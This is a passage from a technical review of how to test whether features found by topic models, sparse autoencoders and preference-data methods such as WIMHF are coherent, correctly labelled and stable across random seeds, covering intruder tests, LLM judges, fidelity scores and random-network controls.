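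Newer work still finds a mismatch between people's judgments and automated scores. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) fitted six kinds of topic model to almost 17,000 articles on the philosophy of science and recruited philosophy students as raters. They measured automated coherence with C_V, which is related to NPMI, using word counts from the articles. Raters did worst on word intrusion with Top2Vec (69%), which had the highest automated coherence, and best with BERTopic (90%), which had the second-lowest.

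Prouteau and colleagues chose intruders about as common as the topic's own words, so that raters couldn't simply pick the rarest word. They later found that the intruders still differed in how close they were in meaning to the topic. Closer intruders were slightly harder to spot, which had made the test easier for some models than for others. Correcting for this didn't change the models' ranking, but they recommend controlling for it in advance.

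In another task, topic word mixing, raters saw eight words and decided whether they came from one topic or two. Top2Vec did best on this task, so its topics were distinct from one another even though each was hard to interpret. A similar task might help with preference data, where one feature may combine several ideas or two features may represent the same one. But the judgment is hard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between raters was 0.27 for mixing and 0.69 for word intrusion.

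### Language models as raters

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé et al., 2025) compared language models with human raters on the same task, which resembles ordinary content analysis. Each rater saw seven documents and fifteen keywords from a topic, wrote down a category that covered them, and then scored seven more documents on how well they fit that category. If the topic is coherent, raters should agree with one another, and with the topic model, about which of the new documents belong.

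The best language models did about as well as people. When judging how well individual documents fit, the larger models had between a 52% and a 67% chance of being at least as good as a randomly chosen human rater. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had only a 22% chance on Wikipedia articles and 30% on summaries of bills in Congress. Language models did less well at ranking whole topics by quality. They agreed only modestly with people, though about as much as one person agreed with the rest of the group. NPMI had essentially no correlation with the human rankings.

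Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge that a language model used this way stands in for only one person. Disagreement among several people about what belongs in a group is one of the best signs that the group is incoherent, and a single artificial rater can't provide it. Asking the same model five times is a poor substitute, since its answers share the same biases and blind spots. The experiment also covered only English texts.

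The closest precedent for testing the features in preference data comes from research on the internals of language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, ran an intruder test, which doesn't require labeling the features first, on sparse autoencoder features from a small language model. Each item had four short texts that activated a feature and one intruder that didn't, so guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time. The intruder always activated some other feature, and the four genuine texts all came from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strength.

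Across 56 features, people found the intruder 65% of the time. This rose to 78% for the strongest tenth of examples, so a test that uses only those examples makes features look more coherent than they are. One third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The human raters were the researchers, who presumably had more patience and knowledge than typical online workers.

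Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, and people usually did better than the model. Paulo and Belrose find it reassuring that people did better, because this suggests the model wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. Today's much stronger models might rely on such patterns and call a feature coherent when no person would see anything in it, so researchers need to repeat the comparison with people for each new model.

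Paulo and Belrose also tried a score that takes less compute, which measures whether a feature's examples have similar embeddings. Its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48. It would be a bad choice for Movva and colleagues' method anyway, because that method builds its features from embeddings. Examples that activate the same feature will tend to have similar embedding differences whether or not people see a shared idea in them.

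### How an intruder gives itself away

Raters can find an intruder without noticing any shared idea, and the best evidence comes from biology. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studied a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The rater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw five stretches of protein with certain amino acids highlighted. In four, the highlights showed where a feature was active, and the fifth was the intruder.

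Highlighting the same number of amino acids at random positions in the intruder made it easy to identify. The genuine stretches were all centred on the point where the feature was strongest, so their middle was always highlighted, while the intruder's usually wasn't. A rule based only on the positions of the highlights found the intruder 80% of the time. When the researchers instead copied a realistic pattern of highlights onto the intruder, the rule's accuracy fell to 20%, the chance rate. Paulo and Belrose also highlighted random words in their intruders, so a similar clue may have helped their raters, though their texts may not have been centred in the same way.

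The improved design still left a less obvious clue in the types of amino acid highlighted. Across 5,640 trials with this design, Claude was right 34% of the time, and a rule that considered only those types was right 36% of the time. In 150 trials, the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid happened to match that of the genuine stretches. Claude's accuracy in those trials was 15%, no better than guessing, compared with 35% in other trials with the same features. Claude's apparent understanding of biological patterns was therefore mostly recognition of a single amino acid.

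Two of their practical findings apply to any test that uses a language model as the rater. Claude was right 28% of the time when the intruder came first in the list and 40% when it came last, so the intruder's position needs to be random. On control trials with an obvious answer, Claude was right only 17% of the time when it had to answer within 16 tokens, and 97% when it had 512 tokens to work through the problem. Without these controls, the researchers might have blamed the features for a fault in their setup.

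### An intruder test for response pairs

In a preference dataset, a feature describes how two responses to the same prompt differ, so each test item must be a pair of responses. The following design is a proposed adaptation of Paulo and Belrose's test to such pairs, not an established procedure.

A researcher picks one feature and draws four pairs in which it has a strong positive value, meaning response A shows more of whatever the feature represents. The intruder is a pair in which this feature is zero but some other feature is about equally strong. Without that other feature, the intruder might be two nearly identical responses, which raters would notice straight away. The rater reads all five pairs and answers: "In four of these pairs, A differs from B in the same way. Which pair is the exception?" Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

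Here is an invented item. Raters would see the full prompts and responses, without the last two columns.

| Pair | Prompt | What A adds | Extra words in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I deep-fry a turkey? | A warning about hot oil | 31 |
| 2 | How do I sharpen a kitchen knife? | A warning about cuts | 28 |
| 3 | How do I make caramel? | A story about a family recipe | 30 |
| 4 | How do I can tomatoes at home? | A warning about botulism | 33 |
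| 5 | How do I use a pressure cooker? | A warning about steam | 27 |

The intruder is pair 3. All five prompts are about cooking, and hot sugar is dangerous enough that a warning would have been natural in that pair too. If the third prompt had asked for a poem, raters could have chosen it without reading the responses. Warnings make responses longer, so A should be longer than the other response by a similar amount in every pair. If A were shorter in the intruder, raters could pick out that pair without noticing the warnings. The responses' overall length should be similar across pairs for the same reason, and raters shouldn't see which response won.

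Before paying anyone, the researcher can check the matching by testing whether a simple program can pick out the intruder using only the word counts and the subject of each prompt. If it is right much more often than the 20% expected by chance, word count or subject still helps identify the intruder. Some control items should have an obvious answer, such as four pairs in which the researcher has added emojis to response A and one pair without them. Others should consist of five random pairs, so that there is no correct answer.

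Matching makes a coherent feature look incoherent when the feature is about length or subject. If four pairs share only that A is longer, people can't find an intruder with the same difference in length, even though "longer" is a clear idea. Running the test with and without matching on length would reveal this, because accuracy would be high without matching and close to 20% with it. The developer would then know that the feature measures length, even if its label describes something else.

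Pairs with negative values need their own trials, because swapping A and B in these pairs and mixing them with the positive ones would assume that the two ends of the feature are opposites. A feature might have warnings at one end and jokes at the other, in which case raters could do well on each end separately and still be confused by a mixture. The trials should also cover weaker values, because a regression on the preference judgments uses those too.

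Reading time is the main constraint. A set of four word lists has 16 words, while five response pairs have ten responses. At 150 words each, that is 1,500 words, or about six minutes of reading. The 1,600 trials needed for a 10-point margin on each of 32 features would take more than 160 hours, and twice that to cover both ends. Shortening the responses would save time but might remove what they share, such as a warning in the last sentence. A more practical approach is to have a language model do all the trials and people do a random subset, if the two broadly agree on which features are coherent.

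For instruction data, the items are simpler, with four answers that activate a feature and one that doesn't. Matching on subject matters even more because there is no second response to cancel the subject out. For example, five answers about cooking, four of which flatter the user, would test whether people see the flattery. If only the four flattering answers were about cooking, the test would mostly measure whether people notice the subject.

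### Coherent groups with the wrong name or no use

Raters in an intrusion test never see the label, so a high score is not evidence that the label is right. In Jedryszek and Crook's experiment, 17 features passed the intruder test, and a language model separately described each one. Every description named the correct type of amino acid. Most also said where in a protein the feature is active, but biological databases supported only 11 of the 16 such claims that the researchers could test. If a language model labeled the feature in the cooking example "discusses kitchen equipment", the raters' scores would be the same. Checking a label requires a separate test, such as asking people to find a wrong label among several or measuring the label's fidelity.

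A coherent group can also be a poor description of the data. The crude word-grouping model that Bhatia and colleagues built had the highest NPMI of the five models they compared. One of its topics consisted of "river", "creek", "lake", "dam" and similar words. But when raters had to match topics to news articles, they found the intruder topic only 39% of the time, against 84% for a standard topic model. Grouping near-synonyms produces coherent topics that reveal little about what the articles discuss.

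A coherent group that describes the data well may still be irrelevant to a developer's question. If the A responses in four pairs use British spelling and the A response in the fifth doesn't, careful raters will find the intruder, but that won't help a developer who wants to know why a model has started refusing medical questions.

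## Testing whether the label describes the concept

A coherent topic can still get the wrong label. Ying and colleagues read 50 typical posts from the senators' topic that might be about either healthcare or reproductive rights, and named it "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights". Research assistants who saw only word lists named it "Planned Parenthood", after the organisation that runs reproductive health clinics. They used "Healthcare" for a different topic, which the researchers had called "Obamacare/Tax Policy". Anyone measuring how often senators discuss healthcare would therefore have counted different posts depending on who had named the topics.

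### Choosing among four labels

To try out tests of labels, Ying and colleagues needed one set of labels that was probably good and another that was probably worse. Members of the team separately named the 100 topics in one of their models, using the top words and 50 posts for each topic. For the careful labels, they kept the 20 topics that they all found coherent and named in much the same way, ten on domestic policy and ten on foreign or military affairs. For the "cursory" labels, they used the names that the research assistants gave the same topics based on words alone. Another coder saw both labels for each topic in random order, along with the words and posts, and preferred the careful label for 19 of the 20.

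In the label intrusion task, a worker reads a post and picks the label that fits it least. Three of the four labels belong to the post's three largest domestic topics, and the intruder belongs to another topic. A post about opioid prescriptions might come with "Drug Abuse", "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights", "Government Shutdown/Congressional Budget" and the intruder "Agriculture". In the optimal label task, the worker picks the label that fits best, and only one of the four belongs to the post's largest topic. A random guess is right 25% of the time in both tasks.

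All the posts were about domestic policy, so a wrong label could be close (another domestic topic) or distant (a foreign or military one). This made a large difference to the share of correct answers:

| Task | Wrong labels | Careful labels | Cursory labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label intrusion | Close | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Label intrusion | Distant | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Optimal label | All three close | 78.8% | 71.7% |
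| Optimal label | All three distant | 96.4% | 91.8% |

The cursory labels did as well as the careful ones with distant intruders, but workers using the cursory labels were wrong more than half the time when the intruders were close. That isn't surprising, since the cursory labels included "Economy" for a topic about student loans, and "Government Spending" and "Debt Ceiling" for two others. Even the careful labels did only moderately well on close distinctions, and Ying and colleagues advise relying less on those distinctions.

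A developer testing the label "refuses the user's request" should compare it with similar but wrong labels, such as "adds a safety warning". If raters only have to distinguish refusals from emoji use, almost any label will score well.

A bad label can still pass either task, because workers only compare it with three others. Someone who reads a post about Medicaid and has to choose among "Planned Parenthood", "Farm Bill", "Banking" and "Debt Ceiling" will probably choose "Planned Parenthood", so a label that is too narrow passes. Adding a "none of these" option would help, but having workers choose the labels in the first place would not, because Ying and colleagues found that workers tend to prefer a label specific to the document in front of them even when the topic is much broader.

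The tasks would need only small changes for preference data. An intrusion item could combine the labels of three features that are active in a pair of responses with the label of one inactive feature. Each label would have to identify the response it describes.

### What a label needs to pass

WIMHF's fidelity check uses an LLM judge instead of people, which makes it affordable to test every label on hundreds of pairs. For each candidate label, GPT-5 mini reads 300 new pairs in which the feature is active. It gives a mark of +1 if response A fits the label better, −1 if response B does, and 0 if neither does. Movva and colleagues define fidelity as the Pearson correlation between these marks and the feature's values:

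fidelity = corr(zᵢ, Aᵢ) for i = 1, …, 300

Here zᵢ is the feature's value for pair i, and Aᵢ is the judge's mark. A score of 0 means the marks and values have no linear relationship, and a score of 1 means they have a perfect positive one.

The best of a feature's five candidate labels passes if its correlation is statistically significant. With 32 features, one or two useless labels would typically pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. The researchers therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of features, so a label passes only if chance alone would produce such a strong correlation less than 0.16% of the time.

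That sounds strict, but the correlation it requires is small. For a correlation r and n pairs, the test statistic is

t = r · √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

With 300 pairs, t has to reach about 3.19. Solving for r gives

r = 3.19 / √(3.19² + 298) ≈ 0.18

The square of 0.18 is about 0.03, so a label can pass when the judge's marks account for just 3% of the variation in the feature's values.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the feature's values are all +1 or −1, with 150 of each, and that the judge picks each response half the time. The correlation is then the share of correct picks minus the share of incorrect picks. A label passes if the judge picks correctly in 178 of the 300 pairs, or 59%, compared with about 150 for random guessing.

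Across the seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 labels pass. Mean fidelity is 0.33, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation. Even an excellent label can't be expected to reach 1, because the marks record only direction, while the feature's values also vary in strength. If the values followed a bell curve around zero, a label whose marks all had the right direction would score about 0.80.

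Another problem with relying on significance is that the correlation needed to pass depends on how many pairs the judge reads. With 3,000 pairs, a correlation of 0.06 would pass, but with 100 it would have to be about 0.31. Wedgwood and colleagues test each label on 100 pairs with large feature values, using a permutation test, which compares the real association with those that appear after random shuffling. Eighteen of their 32 labels pass. This count isn't comparable with WIMHF's 19.6, because a smaller sample makes the test harder to pass and large feature values make it easier.

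Choosing the best of five labels also inflates the winner's score slightly. Correcting for all 160 candidates would raise the threshold only to about 0.21, so this bias matters less than the low threshold. Scoring the winning label again on new pairs would remove the bias.

A low score has several possible causes. Movva and colleagues point out that high fidelity requires an interpretable feature, a good label and a reliable judge. Paulo and Belrose similarly object that this kind of score mixes up the quality of the explanation with the quality of the feature. Their intruder test, which needs no label, can help separate the two. If people find a feature coherent but its label scores badly, a better label is worth trying. If the feature fails both tests, it may not represent a coherent concept.

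### Pairs in which the feature is inactive

The judge receives only pairs in which the feature is active. About four of the 32 features are active at a time, so this excludes about seven in eight pairs for an average feature. The fidelity score therefore can't measure how often the label fits pairs in which the feature is inactive.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary unit in a neural network that responds only to pictures of pets. *Recall* is the share of the unit's activating items that the label covers, and *precision* is the share of the items covered by the label that activate the unit. Of the labels "animal", "dog" and "pet", only "pet" does well on both measures. "Animal" has perfect recall, since every pet is an animal, but poor precision, because it also covers wild animals. "Dog" has perfect precision but poor recall, because it misses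 the cats.

A test that uses only active pairs can detect the fault in "dog" but not the one in "animal". In WIMHF, a vague label such as "is less helpful" could therefore score well on a feature for refusals, even if it also described thousands of pairs without a refusal.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and a feature labeled "refuses the user's request" is active in 16% of them, as on LMArena. The other numbers here are invented:

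| Judge's decision | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| The label fits one response better | 1,440 | 840 |
| The label fits neither better | 160 | 7,560 |

If the judge also picks the correct response in all 1,440 pairs, recall is 1,440 out of 1,600, or 90%. Precision is then 1,440 out of 2,280, or 63%, so more than a third of the pairs that fit the label don't activate the feature. Precision is lower for rarer features. If the feature were active in only 4% of pairs and the judge's rates stayed the same, precision would be 27%.

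For the real LMArena feature, recall may be the bigger concern. Movva and colleagues' LLM judge found explicit refusals in 8.8% of the dataset, while the feature labeled "refuses user's request" is active in 16%. Even if every explicit refusal activates the feature, at least 45% of its active pairs contain none. Those pairs may contain evasive answers or partial refusals, which the label could loosely cover, but a developer who reads the label will probably imagine something stricter.

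Low precision doesn't always mean the label is wrong. WIMHF's sparsity rule sets weaker values to zero, so the feature may be zero even when a response contains a refusal, because other differences are stronger. The label is then reasonable, but the feature's frequency underestimates how common refusals are. For both reasons, the 16% shouldn't be read as the share of pairs that contain a refusal.

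Researchers could fix much of this by reporting three numbers for each label instead of a pass or fail:

- the fidelity score with its margin of error (a score of 0.33 from 300 pairs has a 95% range of about 0.23 to 0.43)
- recall, estimated from pairs in which the feature is active
- precision, estimated by adding a sample of inactive pairs and weighting the two groups by how common they are.

Checking 300 inactive pairs for each of 32 labels would take 9,600 more judgments from a small language model, which is affordable. The model's mistakes will still affect these estimates, but researchers can correct for them with a sample of human judgments.

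Precision matters even more for instruction data, where a label has to fit a single answer. The label "Does not discuss food" fits nearly every answer in most datasets. It could have almost perfect recall for a feature that is active in 5% of answers, but its precision would be only slightly above 5%.

### Annotators' reasons and researchers' ratings

Some annotators for Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred a response. WIMHF doesn't use these explanations, so Movva and colleagues could compare them with its labels. They sampled 5,000 pairs and used GPT-5 to check whether each explanation matched any of the pair's four active features. At least one feature matched for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers used four random inactive features instead.

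In one match, an annotator preferred a bike route because its list format made it easier to follow, and the feature was about itemised lists. In one of the failures, an annotator praised a plot outline for its structure, but the strongest feature was about time management.

A third is a high match rate for features that are supposed to be irrelevant. GPT-5 counted a match if the explanation mentioned the feature at all, and some labels, such as "directly answers with concrete, practical suggestions", fit almost any reason for liking an answer. Each explanation also had four chances to match. If those chances were independent, the overall rates would imply that a single inactive feature matches about 10% of the time and a single active one about 21%.

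The gap is good evidence that active features, as a group, tend to describe what annotators noticed, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular label is accurate. The number of matches per feature ranged from 32 to 866, and a vague label can have many matches without describing its feature well. A missing match is also weak evidence against a label, because many explanations are brief and people often struggle to describe their own reasons. A harder comparison would use features active in other pairs on the same subject, much like the close wrong labels in Ying and colleagues' tests.

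Movva and colleagues also took the ten features with the largest effects in each of five datasets, dropped three that didn't predict the preference judgments once the others were included, and asked three machine learning researchers from outside the project to rate the remaining 47 concepts. The raters judged, yes or no, whether each concept was helpful and whether it was interpretable. A helpful concept was one that would help them understand what people prefer and be worth exploring further. An interpretable concept was one with a meaning clear enough that they could easily decide if a response contained it. By majority vote, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful.

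These ratings show that the labels are clear, which is necessary for anyone to apply them. They don't show that the labels are correct, because neither question is about whether the label fits the feature's values. "Planned Parenthood" is a clear label, and it would have passed. The researchers call the exercise a basic "sniff test", which seems fair. To test accuracy as well, they could have shown raters some pairs with each label and secretly swapped half the labels between features.

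### Good labels for random networks

Swapping labels is a negative control, a test run on material that should fail it. If the material passes anyway, passing the test is weaker evidence than it seemed.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a control of this kind in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, which leaves a network that has learned nothing. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both versions. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used that explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature.

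The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but the gap was wider for smaller models. In a further control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual embedding. The scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring procedure doesn't give high scores regardless of what it is applied to.

The random networks did well largely because their features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, so an explanation such as "activates on the word 'nature'" is accurate and easy to check. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which fits the idea that they represent something more abstract. The labels for the random networks could be accurate, but they described patterns already present in the text rather than anything the network had learned.

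Some researchers thought the result was less damaging than it sounded. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* ("SAE" is short for sparse autoencoder), one participant pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights in 2023, and had found many single-word features but could make little sense of the rest. Others blamed the automatic scoring, which favours features that are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues accept that trained networks may well contain more interesting features, but say that average explanation scores don't show it. They recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and separately measuring how abstract a feature is.

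In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random. GPT-4o mini labeled 200 features from each autoencoder and then used each label to guess which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of the texts did not activate it, so this test can detect labels that are too broad. The guesses were right 90% of the time for an ordinary autoencoder and 88% for one whose features had to stay close to random starting directions.

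That comparison is less dramatic than it looks because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which still allows a feature to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its starting point. A stricter version used fixed random weights to determine which texts activate each feature. About 30% of those features still scored above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

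Labels that describe the surface of the text deserve some suspicion, even when the network and the autoencoder are both fully trained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations of features that rarely reappeared with a new random seed, compared with 11.3% for features that nearly always reappeared.

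The importance of the random-network result for post-training data depends on what a researcher wants to claim. Bhalla and colleagues describe datasets using concepts that a model already represents, so a randomised copy of the model would be a natural control. WIMHF's claims are about the data, so a better control there is to keep the embeddings and replace the features. A feature that responds only to the word "goblin" would be a trivial finding about how a network works but a very useful one about a preference dataset.

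Movva and colleagues did something close to this when they compared their autoencoder with simpler methods. They took the 32 individual embedding dimensions that varied most between responses, then labeled and scored them in the usual way. On average, 12.7 of the 32 labels passed, with a mean fidelity of 0.20. The top 32 principal components did worse, with 4.9 labels passing and a mean of 0.13. The autoencoder did clearly better than both, with 19.6 labels passing and a mean of 0.33. Still, about 40% of the raw dimensions got a passing label, although they had not been trained to be individually interpretable.

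In an easier control that needs no new features, a researcher scores each label against the values of a different feature and checks how high these mismatched scores tend to be. If many exceed 0.18, the researcher should raise the pass mark until mismatched labels rarely reach it.

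## Rerunning with new random seeds

A feature may not reappear when someone reruns the method, even if its label is accurate. To check whether it does, researchers repeat the training with only the random seed changed and look for the same feature in the new results. The feature's reappearance rate is the share of reruns in which they find it.

### How the starting point changes the answer

Most discovery methods start from random numbers and adjust them in small steps until no small step improves the fit to the data. The result is a local optimum, a solution that fits better than any similar one, though a very different one might fit better still. The local optimum a run reaches depends on its starting numbers.

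Clio and Inverse Constitutional AI both use the k-means algorithm to group texts. Suppose four responses have scores for length (0 or 2) and friendliness (0 or 1), with one response for each combination, and the algorithm has to form two groups. It picks two responses as starting centres and assigns every response to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the assigning and moving until nothing changes.

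If the algorithm starts from a short response and a long one, it ends with a short group and a long group. Each response is then 0.5 away from its centre, so the total squared distance is 4 × 0.5² = 1. If it starts from the two short responses, it ends with a friendly group and an unfriendly group, and the total is 4 × 1² = 4. This is a worse fit, but the algorithm stops there because each response is closer to its own centre (1) than to the other (about 1.41). Four of the six possible starting pairs produce groups based on length, and the other two produce groups based on friendliness. A researcher who ran the algorithm once would therefore have a one in three chance of discovering friendliness instead of length.

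Running the algorithm many times and keeping the best fit, as Grimmer did with his 100 starts, would always produce the length groups, which wouldn't help a developer who is worried about flattery. Roberts, Stewart and Tingley make the same point about topic models in *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data* (2016), where they argue that the run that scores best on the model's own objective doesn't necessarily have the best categories.

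### Fifty runs on the same political blogs

Roberts, Stewart and Tingley fitted a topic model 50 times to about 13,250 posts from political blogs, using the same settings and text preparation each time. In *TopicCheck*, Chuang, Roberts and colleagues (2015) built a tool for comparing such runs and applied it to these 50 models. The tool starts with each topic from each run in its own group. It then repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, provided they are similar enough and the merged group would have at most one topic from any run. A topic with no good match is left unmatched, because forcing a match would hide differences between runs.

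Topics about Barack Obama and John McCain appeared in all 50 runs, and a topic about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan appeared in 49. Topics about the economy were less consistent. Half of the runs had one broad topic about it, while the others had a topic about taxes, a topic about the financial crisis, or both. No run had all three. Topics about global warming and women's rights also appeared in only some runs.

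The Obama and global warming topics both made sense to a reader, so a researcher who had seen only one run could not have known that only the Obama topic was stable.

The economy topics also show why a topic's covariate effect, meaning its association with a recorded variable, needs its own stability check. Roberts, Stewart and Tingley found that different local optima can lead to contradictory conclusions. Suppose conservative blogs wrote more about taxes and liberal blogs wrote more about the financial crisis. A run with a broad economy topic might show no difference between the two sides. If a run had only the tax topic and the researcher labeled it "economy", conservatives would appear to care more about the economy. If a run had only the crisis topic and it got the same label, liberals would appear to care more.

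Chuang and colleagues also compared 32 runs of a topic model on captions from more than 200,000 hours of television news. Topics about weather, finance and advertisements for prescription medicine recurred consistently, while those tied to particular events tended to recur less consistently. Topics that recurred more often generally did better on word intrusion tests. Topics about natural disasters were an exception. Their average score was low, at 0.54, and individual scores varied widely. Filtering by coherence alone would have removed many of them, although one about Hurricane Katrina recurred consistently.

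Stability also depends on the kind of model. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, compared Mallet, a widely used program for fitting a classical topic model, with four models based on neural networks. They paired the topics from two runs so as to minimise the average distance

D = (1/K) · Σₖ d(topic k in run 1, its partner in run 2)

where K is the number of topics and d compares two ranked lists of words, giving most weight to the top of the lists. Identical lists have a distance of 0, and lists with nothing in common have a distance of 1.

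Mallet's average distance over ten seeds was 0.30 on summaries of bills in Congress and 0.29 on Wikipedia articles, with fixed settings, 50 topics and the larger of two vocabularies. One of the neural models, D-VAE, scored 0.57 on the bills but 0.30 on Wikipedia, so it would have seemed about as stable as Mallet if tested only on Wikipedia. Mallet was more stable in most comparisons. The neural models looked considerably worse when the other settings varied along with the seed.

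The documents that belonged most strongly to a topic changed more than its words did. For Mallet on the bills, the distance between document rankings was 0.74, compared with 0.30 for words. Near-ties among thousands of documents probably explain part of this gap. The gap still matters for methods that label a feature from a few extreme examples, because a new run may put different examples at the top even when the underlying pattern is much the same.

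Developers of new topic models have paid little attention to stability. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 35 papers that proposed neural topic models between 2019 and 2022, and none of the papers compared models on it.

### Matching features between runs

The features of a sparse autoencoder come in no particular order. Feature 7 in one run may be feature 22 in the next, so researchers have to match features before they can say which ones reappeared. They usually compare the directions that the features represent, which are the columns of the decoder. The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is

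cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two features equals 1 if their directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers then pair the features from the two runs in one of two ways. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature the most similar feature in the other run, even if several features share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

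The choice matters when one run splits an idea that another run keeps together. Suppose run 1 has separate features for refusals and apologies, while run 2 has a single feature that covers both and another for emojis:

| | Run 2: refusals and apologies | Run 2: emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1: refusals | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Run 1: apologies | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both of run 1's features with the combined feature, so both appear to have survived. The Hungarian algorithm pairs refusals with the combined feature and apologies with emojis, because this gives a higher total similarity (0.95 + 0.30) than the reverse pairing (0.40 + 0.80). The apologies feature then has a similarity of only 0.30 to its match, so it counts as missing.

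In very large autoencoders, the two methods rarely give different results. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both and got nearly identical sets of matched features. In a model with 32 features, each merged pair is a much larger share of the total, so it is worth running both and reading the cases where they differ.

The last step is to set a threshold, θ, for calling two features the same. For feature i in the original run and N reruns, the estimated reappearance rate is

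p̂ᵢ = (1/N) · Σₖ 1(maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ θ)

Here vᵢ is the feature's direction, vⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the direction of feature j in rerun k, and 1(·) is again 1 for true and 0 for false. The usual threshold is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, which is loose. If the directions for "friendly" and "formal" are at right angles, the direction halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so a "friendly and formal" feature would count as a match for plain "friendly".

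Researchers can guard against this by comparing what the features do. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the values of matched features agreed on the same text. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched features and no more than 0.03 for the second-best candidates, so the matches were mostly real. They also rotated one run's directions at random, which keeps the angles among them but destroys any correspondence with the other run. After the rotation, no feature passed the 0.7 threshold.

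Features in Movva and colleagues' method, WIMHF, can take negative values, so reversing a feature's direction and the sign of its values leaves the model's output unchanged. One run may learn "discusses food" and the next "doesn't discuss food", and these can be the same feature. When comparing features across runs, researchers therefore need to use the absolute value of the cosine similarity and, if the similarity is negative, reverse the sign of any effect on preference judgments.

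Methods that begin with written principles have no directions to compare, so researchers can instead apply the principles from both runs to the same response pairs and correlate the votes. Matching does not use preference judgments, so it works the same way on instruction data.

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the activations of a small Pythia model. The training text and its order were the same, and only the starting weights differed. A feature counted as shared if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same partner by encoder weights as by decoder weights, and if both similarities were at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared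 30%.

Even with nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. That share seemed to be levelling off above zero as the researchers added runs, which suggests that some features would remain unique however many runs they used.

Many of these unshared features were nonsense, but some were sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the feature was active. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to single characters inside longer words. Features that appeared in more runs had better explanations on average, but a good explanation did not guarantee that a feature would reappear.

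Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, an older language model, so they could compare every feature in a chosen run against 95 other runs. The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The mean looks much better than Paulo and Belrose's percentages, but the two studies used different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match.

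Settings affect stability so much that two studies of the same layer in the same small Pythia model can seem to contradict each other. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features reappeared in both of two other runs when 64 of the 8,192 features could be active at once, but only 3% did when 256 could be active. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained ordinary autoencoders with 16,384 features on that layer, and fewer than 10% of the features had a match above 0.7. The length of training may explain part of the gap, because Lim and colleagues' features were much less stable early in training. A stability figure therefore can't be interpreted without the settings that produced it.

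More training only partly solves the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

Reruns can catch a failure that label tests miss. Heap and colleagues showed that autoencoders trained on a network with random weights can have features with accurate labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders with different seeds on a randomised GPT-2, the stable group of features largely disappeared, even though many explanations still scored well. A feature that reappears across seeds is unlikely to be an accident of the autoencoder's starting weights, but it may still be an artefact of the embedding model.

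### What a missing feature means

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is one useful way to divide up what a model represents, not a complete list of the model's real parts. If so, a missing feature is no more an error than leaving "taxes" out of a list that has "economy". Their features that weren't shared across seeds but were still well explained support this view, as do the economy topics on the political blogs.

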